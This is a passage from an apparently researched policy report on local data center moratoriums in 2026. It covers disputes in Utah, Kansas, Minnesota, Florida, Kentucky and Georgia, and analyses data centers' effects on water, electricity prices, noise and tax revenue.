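The two sides compare Stratos with different alternatives. If the ranch would otherwise keep irrigating, the project could leave the lake slightly better off, and Reason is right that buying an existing water right doesn't have to increase total consumption. If the state could retire the right and leave the water for the lake, Stratos would take nearly 1,000 acre-feet a year from the lake. In either case, Reason's comparison with an office building is wrong for Stratos, since 987 acre-feet is about 320 million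 gallons.

The company's figures may also be too low. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who leads the nonprofit Grow the Flow, told KSL that the plan calls for using 10 to 100 times less water per unit of power than the best plants today. Based on the application's figures, the whole campus would consume about 5 gallons per megawatt-hour if the plant ran at full output. This may be possible, because air-cooled gas plants can use very little water. But the application describes the plant as combined-cycle turbines in one place and reciprocating engines in another, so it is hard to judge how the developers would achieve this, and a binding limit on water consumption would protect the lake better than the company's estimate.

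### Secrecy

Reason's article does not discuss secrecy, though residents of both counties had good reason to complain about it. Box Elder residents had 12 days between the first public meeting on Stratos and the final vote. People who learn about a 40,000-acre project that late may oppose it even if its effects turn out to be modest, and their distrust does not necessarily come from a fear of technology.

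The backlash got worse, as Reason had predicted. The primary results also suggest that the anger went beyond people who lived nearby, since Adams represented Layton, well south of Hansel Valley, though other issues may have contributed to his defeat.

### Why the outcomes differed

Who had the power to stop each project explains the different outcomes better than the lack of zoning, which was a problem in both counties. In Socorro, where the project stalled, the landowner was a public university that needed to stay on good terms with its neighbors and could end the project by itself. The county's planned vote probably added to the pressure. In Box Elder, where the project went ahead, private landowners and a state authority wanted it, and only the county commissioners could have stopped it.

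Timing also mattered. Socorro's residents learned of the plan in March, before the university had committed to it, and had until June to organize. In Box Elder, the public heard about Stratos when the approvals were almost ready. The moratorium, the primary and the ban all came after the county had given consent it could not legally withdraw, so they did not affect the project.

Bak had no record of building data centers and had promised not to go where he was unwanted, while O'Leary had MIDA's support and could offer the county a large new source of revenue.

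An earlier moratorium would have given Box Elder's commissioners time to study the project, but it might not have bound MIDA once they consented. Refusing consent would have been the more effective way to stop the project.

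## Small cities and counties in the Plains, Upper Midwest and South

Many of the places that debated moratoriums in May and June 2026 were small cities and rural counties with few planners and no zoning rules for data centers. Some had a data center proposal to decide on, and others acted as a precaution.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | Proposal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota | One-year pause, 3–2, May 11 | A 5 MW data center |
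| Cave City, Kentucky | One-year pause, 4–1, May 20 | Development plan filed May 11 |
| Citrus County, Florida | One-year pause, 5–0, May 26 | Rezoning that could allow a data center |
| Gardner, Kansas | Six-month pause failed, June 1 | None, developer had withdrawn |
| Hernando County, Florida | First vote for a pause, June 2 | None |
| Edgerton, Kansas | Six-month pause failed, 3–2, June 11 | Planners had rejected one two days earlier |

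### Gardner's motion without a second

The National League of Cities tracker lists Gardner, southwest of Kansas City, among the few places where a moratorium failed, but the city council never voted on it. On June 1, council member Kelly Johnson proposed a six-month pause on applications for any facility that was mainly a data center, but nobody seconded the motion, according to Johnson County Post's *As data centers eye southern JoCo, push for Gardner moratorium fizzles* (2026).

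By then Beale Infrastructure, a California company, had withdrawn its proposal for the 300-acre data center behind the debate. More than 100 residents came to a council meeting about the project on May 4. Beale withdrew two days later because the city had told it to expect no public incentives, according to HPPR's *In Kansas, Gardner data center plan withdrawn by company after resident opposition* (2026). The company had planned air cooling and expected to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons of water a day, a small fraction of Bommarito's estimate for a large facility.

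Other council members saw no benefit in a pause. The city's community development director, David Knopick, said his staff had started researching data centers when Beale applied and would continue. Council Vice President Kacy Deaton asked whether more research was a good use of taxpayers' money if the city might "never get an application for another data center again". She also thought the city could make a future developer pay for much of the research.

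Deaton's concern about cost is reasonable for a small city but a weak objection to a moratorium if staff are doing the research anyway. Gardner's code has no rules specific to data centers, and without a pause, another developer can apply before the city writes any.

Council President Mark Baldwin worried more about the city's reputation with developers. He said the council never got to hear the "pros" of Beale's project, and that refusing all incentives suggested Gardner didn't want to "play ball with any development". He and another member had heard similar concerns from business owners. Johnson replied that she wanted neutral research first, because most of what she had found came from supporters or opponents of data centers.

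### Edgerton rejects a project and a pause

In neighboring Edgerton, the Dubai company DAMAC Digital applied to turn a 400,000-square-foot warehouse into an $860 million data center. The planning commission rejected the plan 3–2 on June 9 (Johnson County Post, *Edgerton denies Logistics Park data center proposal, as city weighs broader moratorium*, 2026). Two days later the city council voted down a six-month moratorium by the same margin (Johnson County Post, *Johnson County residents wanted pause on data centers*, 2026).

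The moratorium would have covered only future applications, so it could not have stopped DAMAC. Carrie Schmidt, who lives within a mile of the warehouse, had asked for an 18-month moratorium. She also wanted both cities to define data centers in their codes and state that no zoning district allows them until a council decides otherwise. Data centers would then have stayed illegal after the moratorium ended.

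Route Fifty names only three failed moratoriums from the tracker. It leaves out Lowell Township, Michigan, and Edgerton, so refusals are more common than its list suggests.

### A 5 MW project in Minnesota

Inver Grove Heights, a suburb of St. Paul, paused a much smaller project. Its one-year moratorium covers new and expanded data centers and freezes active applications, including one for a 5 MW facility at the former Travel Tags property, according to Hoodline's *Inver Grove Heights Pauses Data Center Plans After 3-2 Vote* (2026). City staff are to study noise, water and sewer systems, and whether to change the zoning code.

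Neighbors in Inver Grove Heights feared that even a small data center of 5 MW would disturb nearby homes with noise and strain local utilities. The noise concern seems stronger, because noise depends heavily on the equipment and its distance from houses, while the project's power demand is modest for a metropolitan grid. Baltimore's moratorium would not have covered the project, because it applies only to data centers of 10 MW or more.

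In Port Washington, Wisconsin, opponents targeted tax breaks instead. Voters decided by about two to one to require their approval for such breaks, according to *Data center opposition is winning. Here's the scoreboard* (2026), a tracker run by opponents of data centers. Beale's withdrawal from Gardner suggests that, at least for companies that depend on incentives, control over them can matter as much as a pause.

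### Citrus County, Florida

Citrus County lies on Florida's Gulf coast, north of Tampa. Deltona Corporation, a real estate company, already had 557 acres zoned for industry near Holder and wanted to add about 800 more. In March it said it had not ruled out a data center on the industrial land, according to *Citrus County residents, commissioners in battle over potential data center in Holder*, a report by the Tampa Bay television station FOX 13.

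*Citrus County Datacenter Moratorium, but application already in progress 2026-05-26* (2026), a post by the river protection group WWALS, describes the expansion as a plan for a hyperscale data center. Deltona had not publicly announced such a plan, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*. Residents opposing the rezoning therefore had no company or design to examine.

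The commissioners ordered a draft moratorium on May 12 and adopted it unanimously on May 26 in a packed chamber. Commissioner Rebecca Bays said an AI data center would need more energy than the county could currently provide. Diana Finegan wanted more time to evaluate regulations because the technology was changing quickly.

One objector argued that a pause would only make Citrus County lose jobs and investment that "neighboring communities are actively working to attract", according to The Floridian's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*. But Hernando County, just to the south, gave initial approval to its own moratorium a week later.

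Citrus County's data center moratorium covers rezonings, construction, expansion, building permits and development orders in the county's unincorporated areas, according to the county's *Notice of Hearing on Ordinance* (2026). FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze on new AI data center* describes it as a pause on rezonings. A pause on rezonings alone might have let Deltona build a data center on the 557 acres it already had.

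Deltona's applications remained pending despite the moratorium. The company needed a change to the county's long-range growth plan and a rezoning to heavy industry, which would have allowed other intensive uses as well as data centers. The county's planning commission held a nearly nine-hour hearing in mid-June. 352today (2026) reported that Deltona withdrew both applications on June 23 and that the county canceled the final hearings set for July 14.

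The pause may have influenced the company, but it withdrew only days after the long hearing, so public opposition was probably at least as important. Espy (2026) wrote in *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled* that the dispute had ended "for now". Deltona can apply again, and its original 557 acres will still have industrial zoning when the moratorium expires around the end of May 2027.

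### What Florida's SB 484 leaves to counties

Governor Ron DeSantis signed Florida's data center law, SB 484, on May 7, less than three weeks before the Citrus vote. The law took effect on July 1. According to the opponents' tracker, it makes data centers pay the full cost of their electric service, so that utilities can't shift that cost to residential ratepayers.

The law also says the regional water district must require large data centers to use reclaimed water (treated wastewater), where feasible, instead of new withdrawals from the ground or rivers, according to a document published by Putnam County (2026). The document urges the county to find out whether its pipes could supply a data center before one applies.

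These rules don't determine where a data center may go, and the law appears to leave most zoning decisions to counties and cities. By July 20, Pasco County had adopted a one-year pause, and its staff counted 25 other counties and two cities that had adopted or were considering one, according to Tampa Bay Beacons' *Pasco unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Officials in these counties evidently thought the decision was still theirs. The state may have set some limits of its own, since FOX 13 reported that the bill would keep data centers away from homes and schools.

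A county pause therefore serves a different purpose from the state law. Citrus County can use its one-year pause to write rules on location and noise, but it has little control over the electricity supply, which is Bays's main concern.

FOX 13 reported that the bill would require disclosure of documents that technology companies submit to local governments, but the opponents' tracker says it allows 12 months of secrecy under nondisclosure agreements. Both could be right if disclosure comes after the 12 months. In that case, a company could negotiate with officials throughout a pause like Citrus County's before residents learned its name.

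### Pending projects in other Florida counties

Florida's other moratoriums treated pending projects in opposite ways. Pasco County's planning director, David Engel, said a proposal at a site called Double Branch "is inside this moratorium and cannot proceed".

DeSoto County, southeast of Tampa, adopted a one-year moratorium on July 28 but exempted rezoning applications for a data center on more than 800 acres that residents had protested for months. The county had supported that project and tried to speed it through a special economic program, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). Four commissioners voted for the moratorium, and the fifth recused himself.

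Hernando County, Florida, had no data center proposal. Commissioner John Allocco wanted to study water use and possible health effects before one arrived, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Hernando County leaders move forward with moratorium regulations for data centers*. He said he wasn't opposed to data centers in Florida, but that the commission had spent years protecting the Weeki Wachee River.

### Cave City, Kentucky

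Cave City, in Barren County, Kentucky, depends on tourists visiting nearby Mammoth Cave National Park. In 2025 it annexed farmland for industrial and commercial development. Its zoning code did not mention data centers, so in early 2026 the joint city-county planning commission began drafting rules for them.

One draft would have made data centers a conditional use, but the version the commission approved on April 30 permitted them by right in heavy industrial districts, with requirements for cooling, power generation, setbacks and eventual dismantling. Mayor Dwayne Hatcher had recommended keeping data centers a permitted use on such land, according to WKU Public Radio's *Cave City leaders advance temporary ban on data center development* (2026).

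More than 200 people came to Cave City's council meeting on May 11, according to WNKY's *Cave City community reflects on Data Center-focused meeting*. The council rejected the planning commission's data center rules 4–1, mostly because members thought they were too weak. This left the city with no such rules, so council member Leticia Cline proposed a one-year moratorium. It passed its final reading on May 20 at a meeting that took less than three minutes. Denny Doyle voted no, according to WNKY's *Cave City approves one-year moratorium with second reading*.

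Cline said data centers were wrong for the region because of Mammoth Cave, farming and the city's size. She feared they would take up most of the city's four square miles. That was an exaggeration for the known landowner's roughly 680 acres, which would cover about a quarter of that area even if they were all inside the city. Groundwater seems to have mattered less in the public debate than tourism and the demand on local utilities, but it is still a reasonable concern because polluted water can drain quickly through the region's limestone into underground streams.

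A landowner filed a development plan on May 11, although WKU reported on May 19 that developers had approached local leaders but nobody had proposed a specific project. Z93 Country's *Cave City officials divided over data center moratorium decision* (2026) names the interested developer as Discovery.

### The landowner's lawsuit

Kentucky Industrial Alliance, the company that filed the plan, sued Cave City, its council and the planning commission on June 8. It wants a judge to cancel the moratorium and order officials to review the plan under the earlier rules, according to *Lawsuit challenges Cave City data center moratorium* (Wilson, 2026).

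The company argues that the moratorium amounted to a change to the zoning text, which Kentucky law requires the planning commission to review first at a public hearing. It also calls the pause arbitrary because the council already had proposed rules to consider. Developers made a similar argument against the bans in Monroe and Andover, New Jersey. That argument is probably weaker against a one-year pause, since Cave City's council can say it is using the time to write stricter rules.

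The company also claims a vested right. It says it owns more than 600 acres in the area, bought another 75.8 acres next to the site for about $2 million, paid $2,655 in filing fees and completed some engineering work. The fees are small, and the company could still use the land for another industrial project, so this claim looks weaker than the one about procedure.

Cline disputes that the company filed a complete application. She wrote that it had submitted no plans with its permit request and was trying to act before the council's vote that evening. But she welcomed the lawsuit because it could reveal who was behind the project and whether anyone had signed a nondisclosure agreement. When she asked the mayor and council members about such agreements at a meeting, none said they had signed one.

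Elsewhere in Kentucky, Lexington, Louisville, and Allen and Daviess counties adopted moratoriums with little resistance from data center companies, according to the Kentucky League of Cities (2026).

### Port Wentworth, Georgia

Port Wentworth, a city of about 15,000 next to Savannah, probably did not pause data centers, although The Current GA's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026) reported in July that it had. The minutes of the city's regular council meetings in May and June record no vote to pause them, and the July 16 agenda does not list one. The council also held two other meetings on June 25 and could have voted at either.

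In December 2025 the council had instead added data centers to its zoning code, with a definition and rules on setbacks, parking, accessory buildings and facade materials. The planning commission had unanimously advised against the ordinance three days earlier, according to The Current GA's *Port Wentworth panel advises against data centers* (2025). Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal conservation group, said the city was rushing and that other Georgia communities had much stricter limits on water, energy and noise.

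Port Wentworth had no signed agreement for a data center. City Attorney Scott Robichaux expected one because the Savannah area was growing quickly and "all of these people use data". That is a weak reason to build one in the city, since a data center can serve people hundreds of miles away. The area's industrial land is more likely to attract developers.

Savannah has one of the country's busiest ports, which drives much of the growth around it. Patrick Donovan, a planning commissioner and real estate agent, said 28 percent of Port Wentworth was already industrial. He feared nobody would want to buy a home across the street from a humming data center.

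Water would also limit what a developer could build. The city can pump up to 232,000 gallons a day from the Floridan aquifer and already uses about 200,000. The state does not allow new wells there. City Manager Steve Davis said a data center would use surface water, which the city buys from Savannah, or up to 200,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater. According to Bommarito's figures, the wastewater alone would not be enough for a large water-cooled facility.

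On May 21, three people addressed the Port Wentworth city council about a moratorium, one of them with a petition (City of Port Wentworth, *05 21 2026 Regular City Council Minutes*, 2026). The subject came up again on June 18, but the council instead extended a pause on rezoning land for housing, partly so that wastewater capacity could catch up with growth (City of Port Wentworth, *06.18.2026 Regular City Council Minutes*, 2026). The July agenda packet included a proposal to extend another moratorium, on detention centers (City of Port Wentworth, *07.16.2026 City Council Agenda Packet*, 2026). One of these measures may explain the report of a data center pause.

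Camden County adopted a moratorium in April, the first by a county on Georgia's coast, according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026). That month, officials in Effingham and three other counties near Savannah said they had no formal data center proposals, according to the Statesboro Herald's *SE Georgia leaders discuss data centers as community concerns rise* (2026). By late July, OpenAI was presenting plans for an Effingham data center to a crowded auditorium.

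Savannah's council then prepared to vote in August on a 155-day pause for large data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Savannah to vote on data center moratorium amid Georgia coast concerns* (2026). Coastal Courier's *County approves 120-day moratorium on data centers* reported that in October Liberty County, southwest of Savannah, stopped permits and applications for 120 days, although no data center was under way there. That precaution is easier to understand given that Effingham County had no formal proposal in April and a major project three months later.

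## What the figures on water, power, bills and noise show

### Water

The main water figure in Charlotte's debate was a city staff estimate that a data center under construction near University Place would use up to 1.2 million gallons a day in summer. WFAE compared this to the water use of roughly 4,000 homes, which works out to 300 gallons a day per home, a common estimate for an American household.

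The estimate of 1.2 million gallons a day is plausible for a campus of that size. The project is probably the PowerHouse campus, which is expected to draw 300 to 500 MW. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, and a cooling tower evaporates roughly 80 percent of the water it takes in. At those rates, 1.2 million gallons a day would cool about 100 MW of servers. A 300 MW campus cooled only by evaporation would need about 3.6 million gallons on a hot day, so the estimate is probably based on the campus also using other cooling or running below full power.

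The comparison with homes is less reliable, because 1.2 million gallons is a summer peak and 300 gallons is a household's average over the year. If the campus used the full amount for 90 days and a quarter of it on the other days, it would average about 520,000 gallons a day, about as much as 1,700 homes use.

But homes also return most of their water to a river, through the drain and a treatment plant. They lose perhaps a third, mostly on lawns. If we count only the water lost, the campus would match about 9,600 homes on a hot day and about 4,200 over the year. On these assumptions, "4,000 homes" fairly describes the yearly effect on the river but is much too low for a hot day, when a drought is likely to be at its worst.

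Residents at many hearings asked for closed-loop cooling. The loop recirculates water to carry heat out of the building, but the heat must then be released outside. Cooling towers release it by evaporating water, so a data center with a closed loop can still use a lot of water. Other systems use fans and chillers instead. These air-cooled systems use less water but more energy than evaporative ones, as Koyama, Chen and Saxena explain in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of online opinion about data centers. Generating the extra electricity may offset some of the water saved on site, since many power plants also evaporate water. A council that wants to save water needs to know how the heat leaves the site as well as whether the loop is closed.

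Company figures are hard to compare with a local estimate. Amazon reports that its data centers worldwide withdraw 0.12 liters per kWh of computing load, according to Koyama and colleagues. The Charlotte figure comes to about 0.4 to 0.6 liters per kWh if the campus runs at full power, but it is for a summer day, while Amazon's is a global average. Residents can't learn from either number how much a particular building will take from their river in August. Google promised in June 2026 to report water use each year by location, which would help. Google and Microsoft have also both promised to "replenish" water, but this does not necessarily reduce what a data center takes from the local supply.

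The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, argues that the concern about water is misplaced. In *Data Centers in Maryland*, published after Baltimore's vote, it calculates that data centers accounted for 0.06 percent of the state's water consumption in 2025. The group combined a count of data centers with general estimates of their water use, so the figure is rough, but the true share is probably small. The statewide share is little help in judging the local disputes, though, because Maryland had few large data centers in 2025, and a single new one can strain a town's wells or pipes while barely changing the state's total.

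### Power

A data center running at Baltimore's 10 MW threshold every hour of the year would use 87.6 million kWh. That is as much electricity as about 7,900 Maryland homes use in a year, based on the state's 2024 average of 929 kWh a month per home in federal data from EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At the national average of 863 kWh a month, it would equal the use of about 8,500 homes.

Few data centers run at their full rated power all year. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) assumes that data centers use half of their rated power on average, which would cut the Baltimore figure to about 3,900 homes. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assumes 85 to 98 percent in a model of the Texas grid. The table applies the same calculation to other projects, using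 the average home in each state.

| Project or threshold | Power | Homes, at full power | Homes, at half power |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Tower, Charlotte | 3 MW | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota | 5 MW | 5,100 | 2,600 |
| Baltimore's threshold | 10 MW | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| Woodlawn, Baltimore County | 150 MW | 118,000 | 59,000 |
| PowerHouse, Charlotte (low estimate) | 300 MW | 216,000 | 108,000 |
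| Five proposals to Seattle City Light | 369 MW | 282,000 | 141,000 |

Seattle's council said the five data centers proposed there could use as much power as about 300,000 homes. That roughly matches their use at full capacity, but would be about double their use at half capacity. In Reno, one approved project is expected to use as much electricity as 11,000 to 26,000 homes, which implies an average draw of 14 to 33 MW.

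Comparisons with homes also depend on when power use is measured. A data center's demand is nearly constant, while homes use much more on a hot afternoon or a freezing morning. If homes use twice their average at those times, a 10 MW data center at full power draws the same power as about 4,000 Maryland homes, half as many as at average use. Utilities build for those hours, so the lower number better indicates how much new equipment a data center requires.

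Saving water can require more electricity. If air cooling raised the demand of a 300 MW campus in North Carolina by 10 percent, for example, the extra 30 MW would, by the same calculation, equal the electricity use of about 22,000 homes. That may still be worthwhile in a dry place, but residents who worry about both water and electricity should know about the tradeoff.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance also calculates that data centers accounted for 2.5 percent of Maryland's electricity consumption in 2025. It appears to have divided by the electricity generated in the state, but Maryland imports about 40 percent of its power, so the share of consumption would be nearer 1.5 percent. The lower figure strengthens the group's case that Maryland's own data centers use little power, but Maryland households also pay for the effects of data centers in other states.

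### How a data center affects a household bill

Supply and delivery are the two largest parts of a household electric bill, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Summer 2025 Electric Rates Factsheet* (2025). A new data center can raise either part through four kinds of cost.

The first is energy, the electricity itself. Grid operators generally run the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. A large new customer can bring a more expensive plant into use, which raises the price for everyone.

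Power plants receive a separate payment, for capacity, in return for being available when demand is highest. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale market for 13 states and the District of Columbia, normally buys capacity three years ahead. It decides how much to buy from a forecast of demand, so customers can pay for capacity to serve data centers that haven't been built.

Transmission charges pay for high-voltage lines, and distribution charges pay for the local wires. A large data center often connects directly to the high-voltage grid, so it may make little use of the local wires. Its effect on other customers then depends mostly on who pays for new transmission lines and substations.

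States regulate only part of an electric bill. In Maryland, the Public Service Commission regulates distribution charges, while federal regulators oversee transmission, capacity and energy charges, People's Counsel David Lapp told Inside Climate News. In states such as North Carolina, where utilities own most of their power plants, the state commission also has substantial influence over generation costs. Cities and counties usually control none of these charges.

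### What data centers have cost PJM customers

The best evidence on bills in the mid-Atlantic comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that the wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026 was 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Share of the rise |
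|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | 61% |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | 34% |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | 3% |
| Total, with smaller charges | $76.16 | $114.50 | 100% |

The monitor estimated what capacity would have cost without existing and forecast data centers. These data centers accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50, or 9.7 percent. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the figure was $10.48, or 9 percent, with July included. Neither estimate includes any effect data centers had on energy or transmission costs.

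A charge of $11.11 per megawatt-hour is 1.1 cents per kWh. If utilities passed it on evenly, the average Maryland home would pay about $10 a month. Maryland's average residential price was 22.2 cents per kWh in March 2026, up 17 percent in a year. The capacity cost of data centers would therefore be about 5 percent of the price and perhaps a third of the increase. These are rough estimates, because capacity costs vary within PJM and reach customers at different times.

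The US Energy Information Administration briefly reported a much higher price for Maryland of 35 cents, an increase of 89 percent. It corrected the mistake after state regulators noticed it, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *U.S. EIA Corrects Maryland Electricity Price Data*.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has been above $320 in each of the three auctions since, and would have gone higher without a temporary cap. Utility Dive reported that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in one auction.

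In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity at $325.00 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion for the year starting in June 2028 (PJM, 2026). The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of this, or 38 percent, to data centers. They made up 21,470 MW of the demand forecast, equal to about 16 percent of the capacity PJM bought. Their share of the cost is larger because their demand also raises the price of the remaining capacity. The monitor attributed $29.4 billion of the cost of four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centers.

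Much of that money is for data centers that did not exist at the time of the auction. In the December 2025 auction, they accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers, according to Utility Dive. If the demand forecast is too high, customers pay for capacity that nobody needs.

That now looks like a real possibility. By November 2026, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads so much that PJM's planned extra power purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later that month, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor urged PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They said consumers could otherwise face billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay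 base capacity auction*).

A single local moratorium can do little about these prices. Stopping a 150 MW project like the one at Woodlawn would reduce the data center demand in PJM's forecast by 0.7 percent, and only if the developer did not move it elsewhere in the region. Many moratoriums could have more effect, especially if they made PJM and the utilities more cautious about their forecasts.

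### How much of the increase is due to data centers

Energy accounted for most of the rise in wholesale costs, but the monitor did not say how much of that was due to data centers. It attributed 45 percent of the increase in energy prices in the first half of 2026 to penalty prices, which apply when the grid operator cannot keep the flow on a power line within its limit, and 35 percent to fuel. Monitoring Analytics (2026) argues that PJM often applies the penalties incorrectly. High prices in January also had a large effect, with energy costing $155 per megawatt-hour that month compared with $45 in May. Data centers may have made the grid more congested, but they should not be blamed for the whole increase.

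Other critics blame PJM's rules. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros estimate that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance argues more broadly that the real problem in Maryland is PJM's rules and the limits on utilities owning power plants.

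These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. Data centers raise prices more when the rules slow the building of new power plants or cause the grid operator to buy too much capacity. A study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also opens by blaming a combination of rising demand, retiring plants and slow replacement. The Alliance's claim that data centers "are not to blame for price hikes" goes too far, because the monitor's estimate already excludes what PJM's customers would have paid for capacity without data centers.

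### Studies that find lower rates

The industry is sometimes right that large customers lower everyone's rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. For example, a utility with $100 million a year in fixed costs and annual sales of 1 billion kWh would need to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. If a data center bought another 250 million kWh a year and added $15 million to the annual fixed costs, the charge would fall to 9.2 cents. If it added $40 million, the charge would rise to 11.2 cents.

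Watten and colleagues found that data center growth has tended to lower residential electricity rates in recent years. They estimated in June 2026 that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. By that estimate, the growth in data centers from 2019 to 2024 would have lowered the average household's rates by about 6 percent.

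A simple comparison between states could mislead, because developers may choose places where power is already cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of interstate highways planned in each state in 1947 to estimate the effect of data centers on prices. They argue that these routes affect where data centers go but, after allowing for population and economic output, have no other connection to today's electricity prices. This is debatable, since highways also attracted factories and warehouses, which share the grid's fixed costs too. The statistical link between the highways and data centers is also fairly weak, although the researchers used a test designed for that problem.

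An October 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle similarly found that electricity prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew most from 2019 to 2024, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on the economics of powering data centers. *AI for AI* cautions that demand grew modestly in those years and that the grid had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse their result.

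I see little conflict between these studies and the PJM figures.

Both studies end in 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity price took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues mainly measured how data centers affect rates in the state where they are located, and their estimate for neighboring states was inconclusive. That matters in PJM because data centers in Virginia can raise the price of capacity in Maryland.

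In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues modeled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced data center projects, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. In the model, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh from May to October, or about $18 a month for the average Texas home. About 68 percent of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and 32 percent from transmission charges. Allowing new gas plants next to the data centers reduced the increase to 0.92 cents per kWh, though it would also put the plants' pollution there.

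Developers will probably not build every announced project. In the model, the wholesale part of the increase was 1.12 cents if they built all of them, 0.76 cents if they built three quarters, and 0.67 cents if they built a quarter. If that is right, stopping some projects could help households noticeably, but stopping many more would add little to that.

### What a large-load tariff can do

A large-load tariff sets prices and contract terms for very large customers and is meant to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. It may require a data center to pay for its own grid connection, sign a long contract and pay a minimum charge even if it uses less power than planned. Under the 80 percent minimum reported for Microsoft in Michigan, a company that reserved 1,000 MW and used 500 MW would pay for 800 MW.

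This protects other customers if a utility builds lines or power plants for a data center that closes early or never reaches full size. State commissions usually decide the terms, often in rate disputes. In Duke Energy Carolinas' 2025–2026 rate case, other parties challenged how the utility divided the costs of serving large customers. Koyama and colleagues report that a proposed settlement would lead to a large-load tariff if regulators approve it.

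A tariff does much less to limit wholesale prices. In the Texas model, making data centers pay for every new transmission line would remove at most 0.52 of the 1.64 cents. The rest comes from higher wholesale prices, which everyone in the market pays. A state tariff in Maryland or New Jersey has the same weakness, because PJM sets capacity prices for the whole region.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. This would address the capacity problem much more directly than a tariff, because an inflated forecast of data center demand would no longer raise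 the price for households.

### Noise, generators, jobs and taxes

Noise comes up at nearly every hearing, but people rarely cite measurements. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and a hundred identical machines are 20 decibels louder than one. A 5 MW data center 200 feet from a house could therefore sound about as loud there as a 500 MW campus 2,000 feet away, if both used the same kind of equipment. This supports the concern of neighbors in Inver Grove Heights who worried about noise from a small project. It also suggests that a noise limit at the property line, with a minimum distance from homes, would work better than a limit on megawatts.

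The timing and pitch of a sound matter as well as its loudness. Cooling fans may stay just as loud at night, when traffic usually gets quieter. An Ohio trustee who said data centers could not be louder than the turnpike may therefore be right about the average level but not about nights. Most noise limits also use a scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sounds, so a steady hum can meet the limit and still keep people awake.

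Backup generators pollute mainly when they run, which for most sites means during tests and power failures. Federal standards limit a typical large emergency diesel engine to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kWh. A data center with 100 MW of these engines would emit about 8 metric tons a year if it ran them all at full power for 12 hours, and 64 tons at 100 hours, the usual federal maximum for tests and maintenance. Engines with modern controls emit about a tenth as much. Rules on testing hours and engine type can greatly reduce these emissions. A gas plant that supplies a campus all year is a separate source and pollutes much more.

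The job figures are fairly consistent. At Bommarito's range of 50 to 150 permanent jobs per hyperscale site, a $1 billion project creates one permanent job for every $7 million to $20 million invested. Stratos would be a clear exception if its planned staffing is realistic.

Tax revenue varies much more. Loudoun County, Virginia, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from data centers, largely by taxing the computer equipment inside them. A town can't expect similar revenue if its state exempts that equipment or its council offers a tax break. The sums quoted in Andover and Box Elder County were forecasts that depended on a developer finishing the project, so they are weaker evidence than Loudoun's receipts.

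### What people complain about online

Koyama and colleagues tried to rank the complaints using Reddit posts. They collected 798 relevant posts, used a language model to identify those that opposed data centers, and sorted 243 opposing posts by their main argument.

| Main argument | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce water and electricity | 104 | 42.8% |
| Secrecy and disputed approvals | 83 | 34.2% |
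| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 20 | 8.2% |
| Unassigned | 5 | 2.1% |

Secrecy ranks high, which fits the disputes in Lowell, Box Elder County and Cave City. Better figures on water and power would not satisfy people who are angry that officials negotiated without telling them. Noise does not have its own category, perhaps because it bothers people who live near a data center and most Reddit users do not live near one.

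The ranking is only a rough guide. The sample is small, Reddit users are not typical of the affected communities, and some of the posts are about Canada. The researchers also told the model to count any post expressing concern about water or electricity as opposition, which may have helped put that category first. The posts end in January 2026, before most of the moratoriums.

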